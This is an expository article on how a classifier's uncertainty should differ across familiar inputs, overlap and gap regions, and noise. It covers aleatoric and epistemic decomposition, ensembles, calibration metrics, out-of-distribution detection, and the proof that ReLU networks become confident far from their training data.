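# How a classifier's uncertainty should differ between familiar inputs, in-between inputs and noise, and how to test it

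## Class probabilities and the two kinds of uncertainty

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it may sort photographs into cats, dogs and toads, or blood test results into "ill" and "healthy". Researchers build a classifier from training data, which are inputs paired with their correct classes, called labels. For each new input, the classifier returns one number per class, and these numbers, called class probabilities, add up to one. The class with the highest probability is the predicted class, and users commonly treat that probability as a measure of how far they can rely on the prediction.

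That reading is riskier for an out-of-distribution input, meaning one from a different source than the training data. Many researchers want a classifier's uncertainty to be low near its training data, higher between classes and in gaps in the data, and high on random noise. Testing for that pattern first requires some definitions, because "uncertainty" has several meanings and the usual measures of it can give opposite results for the same input.

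### From scores to class probabilities

The last layer of a neural network classifier produces one raw score per class. Researchers call these scores logits, and they can be any real numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into class probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

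where $z_k$ is the logit for class $k$ and $K$ is the number of classes. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and toad have exponentials of 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the class probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The division forces the sum to one whatever the input was.

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of −98, −99 and −100 give exactly the same three probabilities as 2, 1 and 0, because the common factor cancels. So even if an input produced very low logits for every class, the probabilities would not show it. Google PAIR's *From Confidently Incorrect Models to Humble Ensembles* illustrates the result with a handwritten-digit classifier that labels a shoe a "2" with 100% confidence. The classifier has no "none of these" class, so the most cautious output it can give for a shoe is 0.1 for each digit, and nothing in the softmax formula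 makes that output more likely.

Confidence is the largest class probability, 0.67 in the cat example. It ignores how the rest of the probability is spread. Predictive entropy takes in the whole list:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. Entropy is zero when one class has probability one, and it is highest when all classes are equally probable: 1 bit for two classes, 1.58 bits for three. The cat example comes to 1.20 bits. Outputs of (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) have the same confidence but entropies of 0.97 and 1.37 bits. (With only two classes, confidence and entropy always rank inputs the same way, in reverse order.)

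### Coin flips and missing knowledge

A class probability of 0.5 can arise for two different reasons, which *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates with a coin and a foreign word. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and no further study can improve that prediction. Someone who knows no Swahili would also give a 50% chance that "kichwa" means head rather than tail, but a dictionary would remove the doubt.

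The coin is an example of aleatoric uncertainty, which remains even when the true class probabilities at an input are known, because the label itself varies. It occurs in overlap regions, where the training data contain examples of two or more classes for nearly the same input. The amount depends on which features the input includes. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of predicting whether a house will sell within a month from only its price and floor area. Houses that match on both can still differ in whether they sell in time. More sales records with the same two features would not reduce this uncertainty, but adding the location would explain much of the variation.

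Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about what the true class probabilities are, and more training examples can reduce it. Kendall and Gal (2017) mapped both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty for each pixel of street images in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, and much later work repeats their definitions. Aleatoric uncertainty was higher along the edges of objects and on things far from the camera. Epistemic uncertainty was higher on visually difficult patches, including a footpath that the network failed to segment, where aleatoric uncertainty was not raised.

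The difference can be calculated in the simplest case, where every input is identical and there is nothing to learn except how often class 1 occurs. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, give the standard formulas. If all values of the class probability are assumed equally plausible at the start, then after $s$ examples of class 1 among $N$, the estimate is $\hat{p} = (s+1)/(N+2)$ and its variance is $\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/(N+3)$. With no examples, the estimate is 0.5, its standard deviation is 0.29 and the predictive entropy is 1 bit. After 100 examples, 50 of them from class 1, the standard deviation falls to 0.05, but the estimate and the entropy are unchanged.

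### Splitting uncertainty with an ensemble

A single classifier outputs one list of class probabilities with no margin of error, so *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) assigns it an epistemic uncertainty of zero. To get a nonzero figure, researchers need several plausible answers for the same input. They usually get these from an ensemble, a set of models trained separately on the same task. The average of the members' class probabilities is the prediction, and the members' disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty.

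Many papers take the arithmetic from Depeweg and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*. For an ensemble of $M$ members with outputs $p^{(1)}, \dots, p^{(M)}$ it reads:

$$\text{total} = H\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p^{(m)}\right), \qquad \text{aleatoric} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\left(p^{(m)}\right), \qquad \text{epistemic} = \text{total} - \text{aleatoric}$$

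Total uncertainty is the entropy of the average prediction, and aleatoric uncertainty is the average of the members' own entropies. The difference is never negative, since averaging can only flatten the distributions. Information theorists call it the mutual information between the label and the choice of member. Four members and two classes are enough to see how it behaves:

| Members' probabilities for class 1 | Average | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
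| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.98, 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 (noise input) | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The two middle rows have the same average prediction and the same total entropy. Heiss and colleagues compare the first to several doctors who all find a case too unclear to diagnose, and the second to doctors who give flatly contradictory diagnoses. A patient would act differently in the two situations, but total entropy cannot distinguish them. *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?* (2026) found the same problem along a path of inputs with known label noise. Entropy reached its maximum both where the label was almost purely random and at a far point where the label was not random at all.

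The input in the last row is random noise with no object to classify, so the epistemic part of its uncertainty should be large. But the decomposition detects ignorance only when the members disagree, and here all four happen to extrapolate in the same direction, so the measured epistemic part is zero. The noise also has lower total entropy than the ordinary input in the first row, which makes its classification look more certain.

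How much ensemble members disagree also depends on how researchers train them. Heiss and colleagues note that training each member on its own random resample of the data raises disagreement. Training every member on the whole dataset should lower it. Neither choice depends on how unfamiliar a particular input is. Young (2026) proved a stronger result in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* for two idealised kinds of training. In one, disagreement shrinks to zero while the true epistemic uncertainty stays above zero. In the other, the members fit their training data exactly, and their disagreement equals the randomness left over from the networks' starting values, whose scale the person training them chooses.

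### The models under test

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan et al., 2016) proposed ensembles of neural networks as a simple way to estimate uncertainty. The members usually differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. Training takes a lot of compute, so an ensemble often has just five to ten members.

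A Bayesian neural network gives each weight (a number that training adjusts) a probability distribution instead of a single value. Researchers choose a starting distribution, called the prior, update it on the training data, and average the network's predictions over the updated distribution. The exact calculation is infeasible for neural networks, so practical versions approximate it.

Monte Carlo dropout is one such approximation, and it takes little compute. Dropout sets randomly chosen weights to zero during training to stop the network from memorising its examples. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on after training, so each pass over an input uses a slightly different network. The spread of the predictions over many passes (Grefsrud and colleagues ran 200) replaces the disagreement between ensemble members.

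A Gaussian process instead averages over infinitely many possible functions from inputs to scores. A formula called the kernel determines how strongly each training example influences the prediction for a new input. With the widely used radial basis function kernel, this influence fades with distance, so in a two-class problem the class probability returns to 0.5 far from the data. The method requires a lot of computation on large datasets.

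### Calibration error, log-likelihood and AUROC

A classifier is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 80% of the predictions it makes at 80% should be right. The usual measure is expected calibration error. It sorts test predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its bin's share of the predictions. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives an example with nine animal pictures and five bins of equal width. Two predictions have confidence between 0.4 and 0.6. Their average confidence is 0.545 and one is right, so the gap is 0.045. The four between 0.6 and 0.8 average 0.6875 and three are right, so the gap is 0.0625. The three above 0.8 average 0.867 and two are right, so the gap is 0.2. The weighted average of these gaps is 0.104.

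That figure is sensitive to binning. With ten bins, the same nine predictions give either 0.18 or 0.24, depending on which side of a bin edge the prediction of exactly 0.70 falls. A classifier can also have a low error without being useful. In another of Pavlovic's examples, seven out of ten pictures show cats, and a classifier that answers "cat" with probability 0.7 every time has an error of zero.

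Log-likelihood is harder to game. It is the average logarithm, usually natural, of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class, and values nearer zero are better. Many papers flip the sign and report negative log-likelihood. Suppose a classifier is right nine times in ten on a two-class problem. If it always gives 0.99 to its chosen class, the nine correct answers contribute almost nothing, but the one mistake contributes −4.61, so the average is −0.47. If it always gives 0.9 instead, the average improves to −0.33, which is the best a constant probability can achieve because 0.9 is the classifier's true success rate.

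Both of those scores need correct labels, which a noise input does not have. For out-of-distribution inputs, researchers mostly report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen out-of-distribution input gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen in-distribution one, with ties counting half. For example, if three familiar inputs have entropies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 bits and two unfamiliar ones have 0.4 and 0.9, the unfamiliar input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing all five entropies by ten would not change it.

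### Disputes over the two kinds

Researchers do not agree on what the two kinds of uncertainty are or how to measure them. The ICLR blog post *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* illustrates this with an example in which training has left only two possibilities: the probability of class 1 is exactly 0, or it is exactly 1. Researchers who define epistemic uncertainty by how much the remaining possibilities disagree would say it is at its maximum. Those who define it by how many possibilities remain would say it is close to zero, since there are only two. Others define it by how densely the training data cover the neighbourhood of the input, which the example does not specify.

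Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) argue against the entropy formulas in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. They hold that epistemic uncertainty should be highest under complete ignorance, which they take to mean that every value of the class probability is equally plausible. The formulas give that state only 0.28 bits, far below the 0.92 bits of the split ensemble in the table. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) uses variances instead of entropies on the ground that they avoid such objections. That looks wrong for this objection, because the variance of the class probability is also lower under complete ignorance (0.08) than for the split ensemble (0.24).

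Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that with finite training data the average entropy, used as the aleatoric figure, is only an estimate of the uncertainty that would remain with unlimited data, and possibly a very poor one. In the split ensemble, for example, the aleatoric part is 0.08 bits because each member is nearly certain, but at least two of the four are badly wrong, and the label might really be as unpredictable as a coin flip. In practice, the aleatoric and epistemic estimates also tend to rise and fall together. Mucsányi and colleagues compared them for twelve methods and found rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, as reported in the ICLR Blogposts article.

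Young objects to defining epistemic uncertainty as the part of uncertainty that more training data can remove. In Young's construction there are two possible inputs, A and B. All the training data come from A, where labels are fair coin flips. At B the label equals a hidden bit, 0 or 1, that has no effect on anything at A. The uncertainty about B's label is one bit, all of it epistemic by the mutual-information formula, and a single example from B would remove it, but a million more from A would not reduce it. The definition therefore holds only if "more training data" includes data from inputs not yet sampled. This matters for gap regions, the areas between clusters of training examples, because collecting more data from the same source may never put an example there.

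## The desired pattern: arguments for it and objections

Safety is one argument for a classifier to have low confidence on inputs unlike anything in its training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) calls it a minimal requirement that a classifier not make high-confidence predictions far from its training data. When confidence is low, a self-driving car can use its other sensors, or a diagnosis system can ask a doctor to check the result, but a confident mistake would not trigger either safeguard.

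A tutorial from TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, sets out the same expectation for two classes of points arranged in interlocking crescents. A good model should give probabilities close to 0 or 1 near the training data and close to 0.5 far away. This description leaves out overlap regions, where training examples are plentiful but a probability near 0 or 1 would be wrong. A fuller statement separates the two kinds of uncertainty:

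| Input | Training examples nearby | Class probabilities wanted | Aleatoric uncertainty | Epistemic uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inside one class's cluster | Many, all of one class | One close to 1 | Low | Low |
| Overlap region | Many, of several classes | Spread out to match the mixture | High | Low |
| Gap region | None, but clusters on either side | Usually spread out | Unknown | High |
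| Noise input | None | Equal | Undefined, as there is no correct label | High |

### Overlap regions and gap regions

An input can lie "between classes" in two ways. Suppose a classifier predicts a fish's sex from its length, and the training data contain hundreds of fish about 30 cm long, half of them female. Then 30 cm is in a region where the classes overlap. The classifier should give each sex a probability of 0.5, and hundreds more fish of that length would not change this.

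Now suppose that every male in the data is shorter than 25 cm and every female is longer than 45 cm. A length of 35 cm is then in a gap region. The boundary between the sexes might be sharp, at 30 cm or at 40 cm, or the sexes might be evenly mixed across the gap. A prediction of 0.5 is again reasonable, but here the reason is epistemic uncertainty. Measuring a few dozen fish of about that length would remove most of that uncertainty. Until then, the aleatoric uncertainty at 35 cm is also unknown.

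An ordinary classifier may handle the overlap well and the gap badly. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) distinguishes between an input's distance from the training data and its distance from the decision boundary, where the top classes tie. A standard classifier's uncertainty depends mainly on distance from the boundary. In the fish example, training might put the boundary at 33 cm. The classifier would then be uncertain around 33 cm but could be confident at 28 or 42 cm, although the training data has no fish of those lengths either.

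### Three pictures of a prediction

Malinin and Gales (2018) illustrated the distinction with three triangles in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*. Each point in a triangle is a possible list of probabilities for three classes. At a corner, one class has probability one, and at the centre each class has probability one third. The shading shows how plausible each list is for a particular input.

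The shading for a confident prediction is a narrow peak at one corner. For an ambiguous input in an overlap region, it is a narrow peak at the centre, because there is good evidence that the classes are equally likely. For an unfamiliar input, the shading is flat, so every list is equally plausible. Malinin and Gales call ambiguity a "known-unknown" and unfamiliarity an "unknown-unknown". They treat unfamiliarity as a third kind of uncertainty, whereas Bayesian methods, like the table above, class it as epistemic.

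The shading in these pictures follows a Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive number $\alpha_k$ for each class. These numbers act roughly like counts of examples. The average probability of class $k$ is $\alpha_k/\alpha_0$, where $\alpha_0$ is the sum of all the numbers, and a larger sum gives a narrower peak. Values of (100, 100, 100) give the ambiguous picture and (1, 1, 1) the unfamiliar one. Both give each class an average probability of one third, so both average predictions have the maximum entropy of 1.58 bits. But the standard deviation of each class probability is 0.03 for the ambiguous input and 0.24 for the unfamiliar one.

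A softmax classifier outputs only the average. Malinin and Gales show that its probabilities are the average of the distribution with $\alpha_k = e^{z_k}$, where $z_k$ is the logit for class $k$. Adding 5 to every logit would make each $\alpha_k$ about 148 times larger, and the peak much narrower, without changing any class probability. Ordinary training therefore leaves the width of the peak undetermined. Malinin and Gales explicitly train their networks to give sharp peaks on training inputs and flat distributions on out-of-distribution ones. This requires examples of out-of-distribution inputs, for which they suggest synthetic points near the edge of the training data or a different real dataset.

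According to Heiss and colleagues, ensembles often give a fourth picture for very unfamiliar inputs, in which the members' predictions end up in different corners of the triangle. Taken literally, this would mean that the label is not random and only its value is unknown. Heiss and colleagues advise against that reading and would treat both this picture and the flat one as very high epistemic uncertainty.

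Hein and colleagues state a weaker requirement than the one in the three pictures. It concerns only confidence, so a classifier could meet it without distinguishing ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones.

### Counting examples

Much of the pattern follows from the counting formulas that Grefsrud and colleagues use, in which the mean after $s$ examples of class 1 among $N$ is $(s+1)/(N+2)$. The flat prior behind them is called Beta(1,1). Imagine dividing the range of inputs into small cells and treating each cell as a separate counting problem:

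| Cell | Examples of class 1 | Mean | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inside a cluster | 10 of 10 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Overlap region | 50 of 100 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Gap region or noise | 0 of 0 | 0.5 | 0.29 |

The mean is the class probability. Only the standard deviation, which measures epistemic uncertainty, separates the overlap cell from the empty one.

Real classifiers cannot treat cells separately, because almost all cells are empty. Even if each pixel can only be black or white, there are $2^{784}$ possible images of 28 by 28 pixels, or about $10^{236}$. A classifier has to use evidence from similar inputs. Suppose the clusters on either side of a gap each provide the equivalent of one example for inputs in the gap. If the clusters belong to different classes, the mean in the gap is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.22, slightly less than in a cell with no evidence. If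 both clusters belong to class 1, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.19, so the classes should not always have equal probabilities in a gap. Noise that resembles nothing in the training data has no such evidence, so its mean stays at 0.5 and its standard deviation at 0.29. This gives the order that many researchers want, with noise the most uncertain, but the counting argument does not determine how much evidence one input should provide about another, and several objections to the pattern concern that question.

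An estimate that leans towards 0.5 when data are scarce cannot be unbiased. An unbiased estimate equals the true probability when averaged over all the datasets that chance might have produced. With no examples, the only possible dataset is the empty one, so the estimate is a fixed number. If that number is 0.5, it is correct only where the true probability is 0.5. The bias shrinks as data accumulate. With a true probability of 0.9, the average estimate is 0.63 after one example and 0.899 after a thousand.

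Grefsrud and colleagues work this out for a family of priors, Beta($\alpha$, $\alpha$), which give the estimate $(s+\alpha)/(N+2\alpha)$. The estimate is unbiased only when $\alpha = 0$. It then equals the observed frequency $s/N$, which is undefined when there are no examples. After a single example of class 1, it gives class 1 a probability of 1 with a variance of 0. If the true probability is 0.9, there is an 18% chance that the second example will differ from the first, and the log-likelihood penalty for giving it zero probability is then infinite. A larger $\alpha$ keeps the estimate closer to 0.5. With $\alpha = 10$, one example moves it only from 0.5 to 0.52.

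Grefsrud and colleagues conclude that researchers should discuss calibration and out-of-distribution predictions separately. The bias is negligible where training examples are plentiful, and it is desirable where they are scarce because it makes confident errors less likely.

### The worst case outside the training domain

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) give a different argument for equal probabilities in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*. One of their examples is a weather chatbot that must identify which of its functions a message calls for. Users can type anything, but the training data contain only questions about weather. Liu and colleagues treat prediction on messages about anything else as a game in which the model outputs its class probabilities, and "nature" then chooses the true ones to give the model the worst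 possible score.

With two classes and negative log-likelihood as the penalty, a prediction of 0.9 and 0.1 has a worst-case penalty of 2.30, which occurs when the second class is correct. A prediction of 0.5 and 0.5 has a penalty of 0.69 whichever class is correct. Any unequal prediction gives one class a probability below 0.5, and the penalty exceeds 0.69 if that class is correct, so equal probabilities have the smallest worst-case penalty.

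For an input $x$ that may or may not belong to the training domain, the best worst-case prediction is a mixture:

$$p(y \mid x) = p_{\text{in}}(y \mid x)\, P(x \text{ in domain}) + \frac{1}{K}\, P(x \text{ not in domain})$$

Here $p_{\text{in}}$ is the prediction learned from the training data and $K$ is the number of classes. If there are two classes, the learned probability of class 1 is 0.95, and the input has a 60% chance of being in the domain, then class 1 gets a probability of $0.95 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.77$.

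The proof takes both the learned prediction and the true domain probability as given. It assumes nothing about labels outside the domain except that the probabilities of the $K$ classes add up to one. It also requires a strictly proper scoring rule, one that only the true probabilities optimise. Log-likelihood and the Brier score (the squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcome) both qualify. Expected calibration error does not, because a classifier can bring it to zero while ignoring the input. Liu and colleagues use the formula to show that the best solution depends on the domain probability, so a good classifier needs some way to estimate it. They do not offer the formula as a practical algorithm.

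Assuming nothing about the labels of unfamiliar inputs is very pessimistic. Suppose an expert has good reason to give one such input a 95% chance of belonging to class 1. Predicting 0.95 would then give an average log loss of 0.20, compared with 0.69 for predicting 0.5. Equal probabilities minimise the worst-case loss, but they can be a poor choice when there is good evidence about the label.

Liu and colleagues argue that a model needs a good measure of how far an input is from the training data to estimate the domain probability. They call a model distance-aware if some measure of its uncertainty rises with this distance, which they define as the average squared distance to the training inputs. This definition works for inputs far from all the training data but fails in gaps between clusters. For example, with equal clusters at −1 and +1 on a line, the average squared distance is 2 at either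 cluster and only 1 at the midpoint, so a model could be distance-aware and have its lowest uncertainty in the middle of the gap. Using the distance to the nearest training examples would avoid this problem. The Gaussian process that Liu and colleagues present as the classic distance-aware model can still be uncertain in gaps, because its uncertainty falls near individual training examples.

### Extreme inputs of a familiar kind

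Heiss and colleagues expect epistemic uncertainty to rise far from the training data when there is no strong prior knowledge, but they give an example to show that distance alone is not a sufficient reason for doubt. A classifier uses an electronic component's temperature to predict whether it will fail. The training data run from 10°C to 120°C, and every component above 100°C failed. A component at 500°C is far outside that range, but it will almost certainly fail too.

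They extend the example to data in general. If a class becomes more likely as inputs move in a certain direction, an input much further along that direction probably belongs to the class. Its epistemic uncertainty should fall between the minimum and the maximum, because many real trends continue but some do not. An input equally far away at right angles to the trend should have higher epistemic uncertainty. For the electronic component, such an input could combine an ordinary temperature with a voltage far beyond any in the training data.

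A trend can also reverse outside the range of the training data. A classifier trained only on patients with low or normal blood sugar could learn that higher readings mean better health, and it would be confidently wrong about a patient with dangerously high blood sugar. Nothing in the training data distinguishes this case from that of the 500°C component. We are confident about the component because we know how heat damages electronics.

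An ensemble can become confident without that knowledge. Suppose two members give logits for failure that rise by 0.05 and 0.15 for each degree above 100°C (with the logit for survival fixed at zero). At 120°C the logits are 1 and 3, so the failure probabilities are 0.73 and 0.95. At 500°C the logits are 20 and 60, and both probabilities are almost exactly 1. The difference between the logits has grown from 2 to 40, but the probabilities are now nearly identical. Heiss and colleagues suggest that the expectation that uncertainty rises with distance may suit disagreement between logits better than disagreement between probabilities, and their calibration method, JUCAL, adjusts the logits accordingly.

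The objection is much weaker for noise. In an image with thousands of pixels, a random direction is almost at right angles to any particular trend, so few people would defend a confident prediction on noise by saying that it continues the trend.

### Which distance

Whether an input is far from the training data depends on how distance is measured. For example, if a strip of four pixels has brightness 1, 0, 1, 0, shifting its stripes by one pixel gives 0, 1, 0, 1, which is a Euclidean distance of 2 from the original. A plain grey strip of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 is only 1 away. By this measure, an image with no pattern is closer to the original than the same stripes moved by one pixel.

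Liu and colleagues accept this and require a "meaningful" distance, such as similarity of meaning between sentences. They also need the network's hidden layers, which turn an input into a list of internal features, to preserve that distance approximately. If $h(x)$ stands for the features of input $x$ and $d$ for the meaningful distance, they require

$$L_1\, d(x_1, x_2) \le \lVert h(x_1) - h(x_2) \rVert \le L_2\, d(x_1, x_2)$$

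for some positive constants $L_1$ and $L_2$. The lower bound stops the network from mapping clearly different inputs to nearly the same features. The upper bound stops it from magnifying trivial changes. Their method, SNGP (Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process), enforces these bounds by limiting how far each layer can stretch its input, and then replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process.

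Liu and colleagues argue that the two bounds usually lead a network to preserve a meaningful distance. But the inequality can hold for any distance $d$, including pixel distance, so it does not by itself ensure that the preserved distance reflects similarity of content. Preserving distance also competes with learning the task. In SNGP, a tight limit on stretching can leave a layer barely changing its input, while a loose limit can fail to preserve distance. Liu and colleagues recommend searching for the tightest limit that does not reduce accuracy.

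A network's own features are also a biased measure of distance. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained on cats and dogs, which learns features that distinguish the two. An aeroplane might have some of these features, so the classifier may confidently label it a cat or a dog, although it looks like neither.

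### The choice of prior

Bayesian methods average over every explanation that fits the data, but D'Angelo and Henning (2021) argue in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* that this does not guarantee the desired pattern. In their thought experiment, a model allows only two hypotheses, which make different predictions for every input. Once the training data have ruled one out, no epistemic uncertainty remains for any input, however far it is from the data. The Bayesian calculation is correct, but uncertainty does not rise for distant inputs because the prior contained no hypotheses that agree near the data and differ elsewhere.

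A Gaussian process with a radial basis function kernel has a prior with many such hypotheses. Its uncertainty starts at the same level everywhere and falls only near training examples. With one noiseless example and a starting variance of 1, the variance at distance $r$ is $1 - e^{-r^2/\ell^2}$, where the length scale $\ell$ sets how quickly an example's influence fades with distance. The variance is 0 at the example, 0.63 at one length scale and 0.98 at two. The user still has to choose or fit $\ell$, which determines what counts as far away.

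Most neural networks imply a different prior. ReLU networks use units that output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. A Bayesian ReLU network of infinite width is also a Gaussian process, with its own kernel. D'Angelo and Henning found that the starting uncertainty under this kernel varies from place to place, and they saw no sign that the kernel measures distance. They therefore see no principled reason to expect the network's uncertainty to rise away from the data.

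They also argue that high uncertainty far from the data can conflict with good generalisation. They fitted two Gaussian processes to data with a known repeating pattern. The one with a periodic kernel confidently continued the pattern into regions without data, while the one with a radial basis function kernel became uncertain there. The periodic kernel had about half the mean squared error on held-out test data (0.014 compared with 0.029). Each error varied widely between runs, but the argument does not depend on the exact figures, because the confident extrapolation is correct if the pattern continues.

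Uncertainty far from the data may still be desirable when there is no such knowledge, but these arguments show that researchers have to build it in, which is awkward for neural networks. According to D'Angelo and Henning, existing ways to build it in through the prior require the user to specify in advance the set of inputs where the desired behaviour should hold, and they compare this to training on out-of-distribution examples.

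### Equal probabilities or "none of these"

Equal probabilities are a strange answer for noise. If a cat-and-dog classifier returns 0.5 and 0.5 for random pixels, its output literally means that the image has an even chance of showing a cat. It would return the same probabilities for a blurred photograph that does show a cat or a dog. *Unified Classification and Rejection* (2023) attributes the problem to softmax and proposes adding an outlier class, so that the probabilities of this class and the known classes sum to one.

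Others keep the original classes and try to lower confidence on unfamiliar inputs. Hein and colleagues train a classifier to give every class equal probability on noise images. Outlier exposure, which *Text Classification Under Class Distribution Shift* (2025) describes, does the same with real out-of-distribution examples. *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (2018) also aims to lower the probabilities of known classes on unknown inputs, rather than to estimate the probability that an input is unknown.

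*Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020) objects to an extra class on practical grounds, because researchers would have to collect examples of outliers, whose distribution is usually too complex to model. For a classifier of cats and dogs, outliers include aeroplanes, X-rays and static, and no sample can represent them fully. Outlier exposure has a similar weakness, because a classifier trained to have low confidence on one collection of outliers may still be confident on others.

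A simpler alternative is to refuse to classify an input when its highest class probability, or the margin over the second highest, falls below a threshold. This fails when the classifier is confident about an input it should reject. Hein and colleagues prove that ReLU networks become almost completely confident far from the data in nearly every direction, and they point out that such a threshold cannot detect these inputs.

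In the example above, the learned prediction was 0.95 for class 1 and the input had a 60% chance of being in the domain. The worst-case formula of Liu and colleagues splits the other 40% equally between the two classes and returns 0.77 and 0.23. A classifier with a "none of these" output could instead return 0.57, 0.03 and 0.40. Both predictions use the same information, but only the second shows why confidence is low. Someone given 0.77 and 0.23 cannot tell whether the input is a slightly ambiguous member of the known classes or may not belong to any of them.

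A separate "none of these" output, if it works, describes noise better than equal probabilities do. The worst-case argument assumes that one of the $K$ classes is correct, which is false for noise. Equal probabilities make more sense when the input must belong to a known class, though they can still be wrong. If a form accepts only digits and someone writes a 5 that looks like an S, both "none of these" and equal probabilities for all ten digits are wrong.

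Li and colleagues doubt that uncertainty can be used to detect out-of-distribution inputs. They argue that high uncertainty and being out-of-distribution are different properties, and that a classifier trained only on its own classes cannot be expected to identify inputs from outside those classes.

### What the uncertainty is for

Some of these disagreements arise because people want uncertainty for different purposes. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) show that the best possible score differs between tasks. For detecting out-of-distribution inputs, it is the input's probability density under the outside source divided by its density under the training source, which does not depend on labels. For choosing which inputs to label next, it is the expected reduction in the model's error after retraining. Another task is to find inputs with high regret,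 meaning the part of the model's expected error that it would avoid by using the true class probabilities.

These purposes lead to different treatment of the 500°C component. An out-of-distribution detector should flag it because such a temperature never occurs in the training data. But if the classifier predicts failure with near certainty, its regret is close to zero. The purposes also differ for noise images. A detector should flag them, but paying someone to label them would be pointless.

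The purpose also determines how to weigh overlap regions against gap regions. Paplhám and colleagues consider a classifier that may decline to answer, and whose user wants to limit both total error and regret. They prove that the best rule declines when

$$(1-\lambda)\,A(x) + \lambda\,E(x)$$

exceeds a threshold. $A(x)$ is the true aleatoric uncertainty, $E(x)$ is the regret, and $\lambda$ lies between 0.5 and 1. Suppose an overlap input has $A = 0.6$ and $E = 0.1$, while a gap input has $A = 0.1$ and $E = 0.5$. A user who cares only about total error sets $\lambda = 0.5$. The scores are then 0.35 and 0.30, so the classifier should decline the overlap input first. A user who cares only about errors due to missing knowledge sets $\lambda = 1$, and the scores of 0.1 and 0.5 put the gap input first.

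Paplhám and colleagues compared fourteen methods on datasets in which several people had labelled each image. Some methods ranked near the top for one purpose and near the bottom for another. The comparison needed repeated labels because regret is defined relative to the true class probabilities, which one label per image does not reveal. Noise has no true class probabilities, so regret cannot be used to judge a classifier's uncertainty on it.

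## Mathematical results on inputs far from the data and in gaps

For some classifiers, researchers can use the formula that the network computes to prove how uncertainty behaves on unfamiliar inputs, without testing any. The best-known proof concerns ReLU networks and inputs far from the training data. Others concern networks with a probability distribution over their weights, networks that measure distance, and gaps between clusters of training examples.

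### Why ReLU networks become certain

A ReLU unit outputs zero for negative sums and leaves positive ones unchanged, so it is either on or off for any given input. As long as no unit switches, every layer only multiplies and adds, so each logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The inputs that share one on-off pattern form a region with flat sides. Hein and colleagues write the logits within a region as $f(x) = Vx + a$, where the matrix $V$ has one row per class and $a$ is a list of constants. Each region has its own $V$ and $a$. A network with $N$ units has at most $2^N$ on-off patterns, so the number of regions is finite.

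Multiplying an input $x$ by a growing number $r$ moves it along a ray, a straight line away from the origin. Each region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, so a ray that leaves a region cannot return to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually stays in one of them.

In that last region, the difference between the logits of classes $k$ and $l$ is

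$$f_k(rx) - f_l(rx) = r\,(v_k - v_l)\cdot x + (a_k - a_l)$$

where $v_k$ is the row of $V$ for class $k$. The second term is fixed and the first grows in proportion to $r$. One class therefore pulls ahead of all the others by an ever larger margin, and softmax turns that margin into a probability that tends to one.

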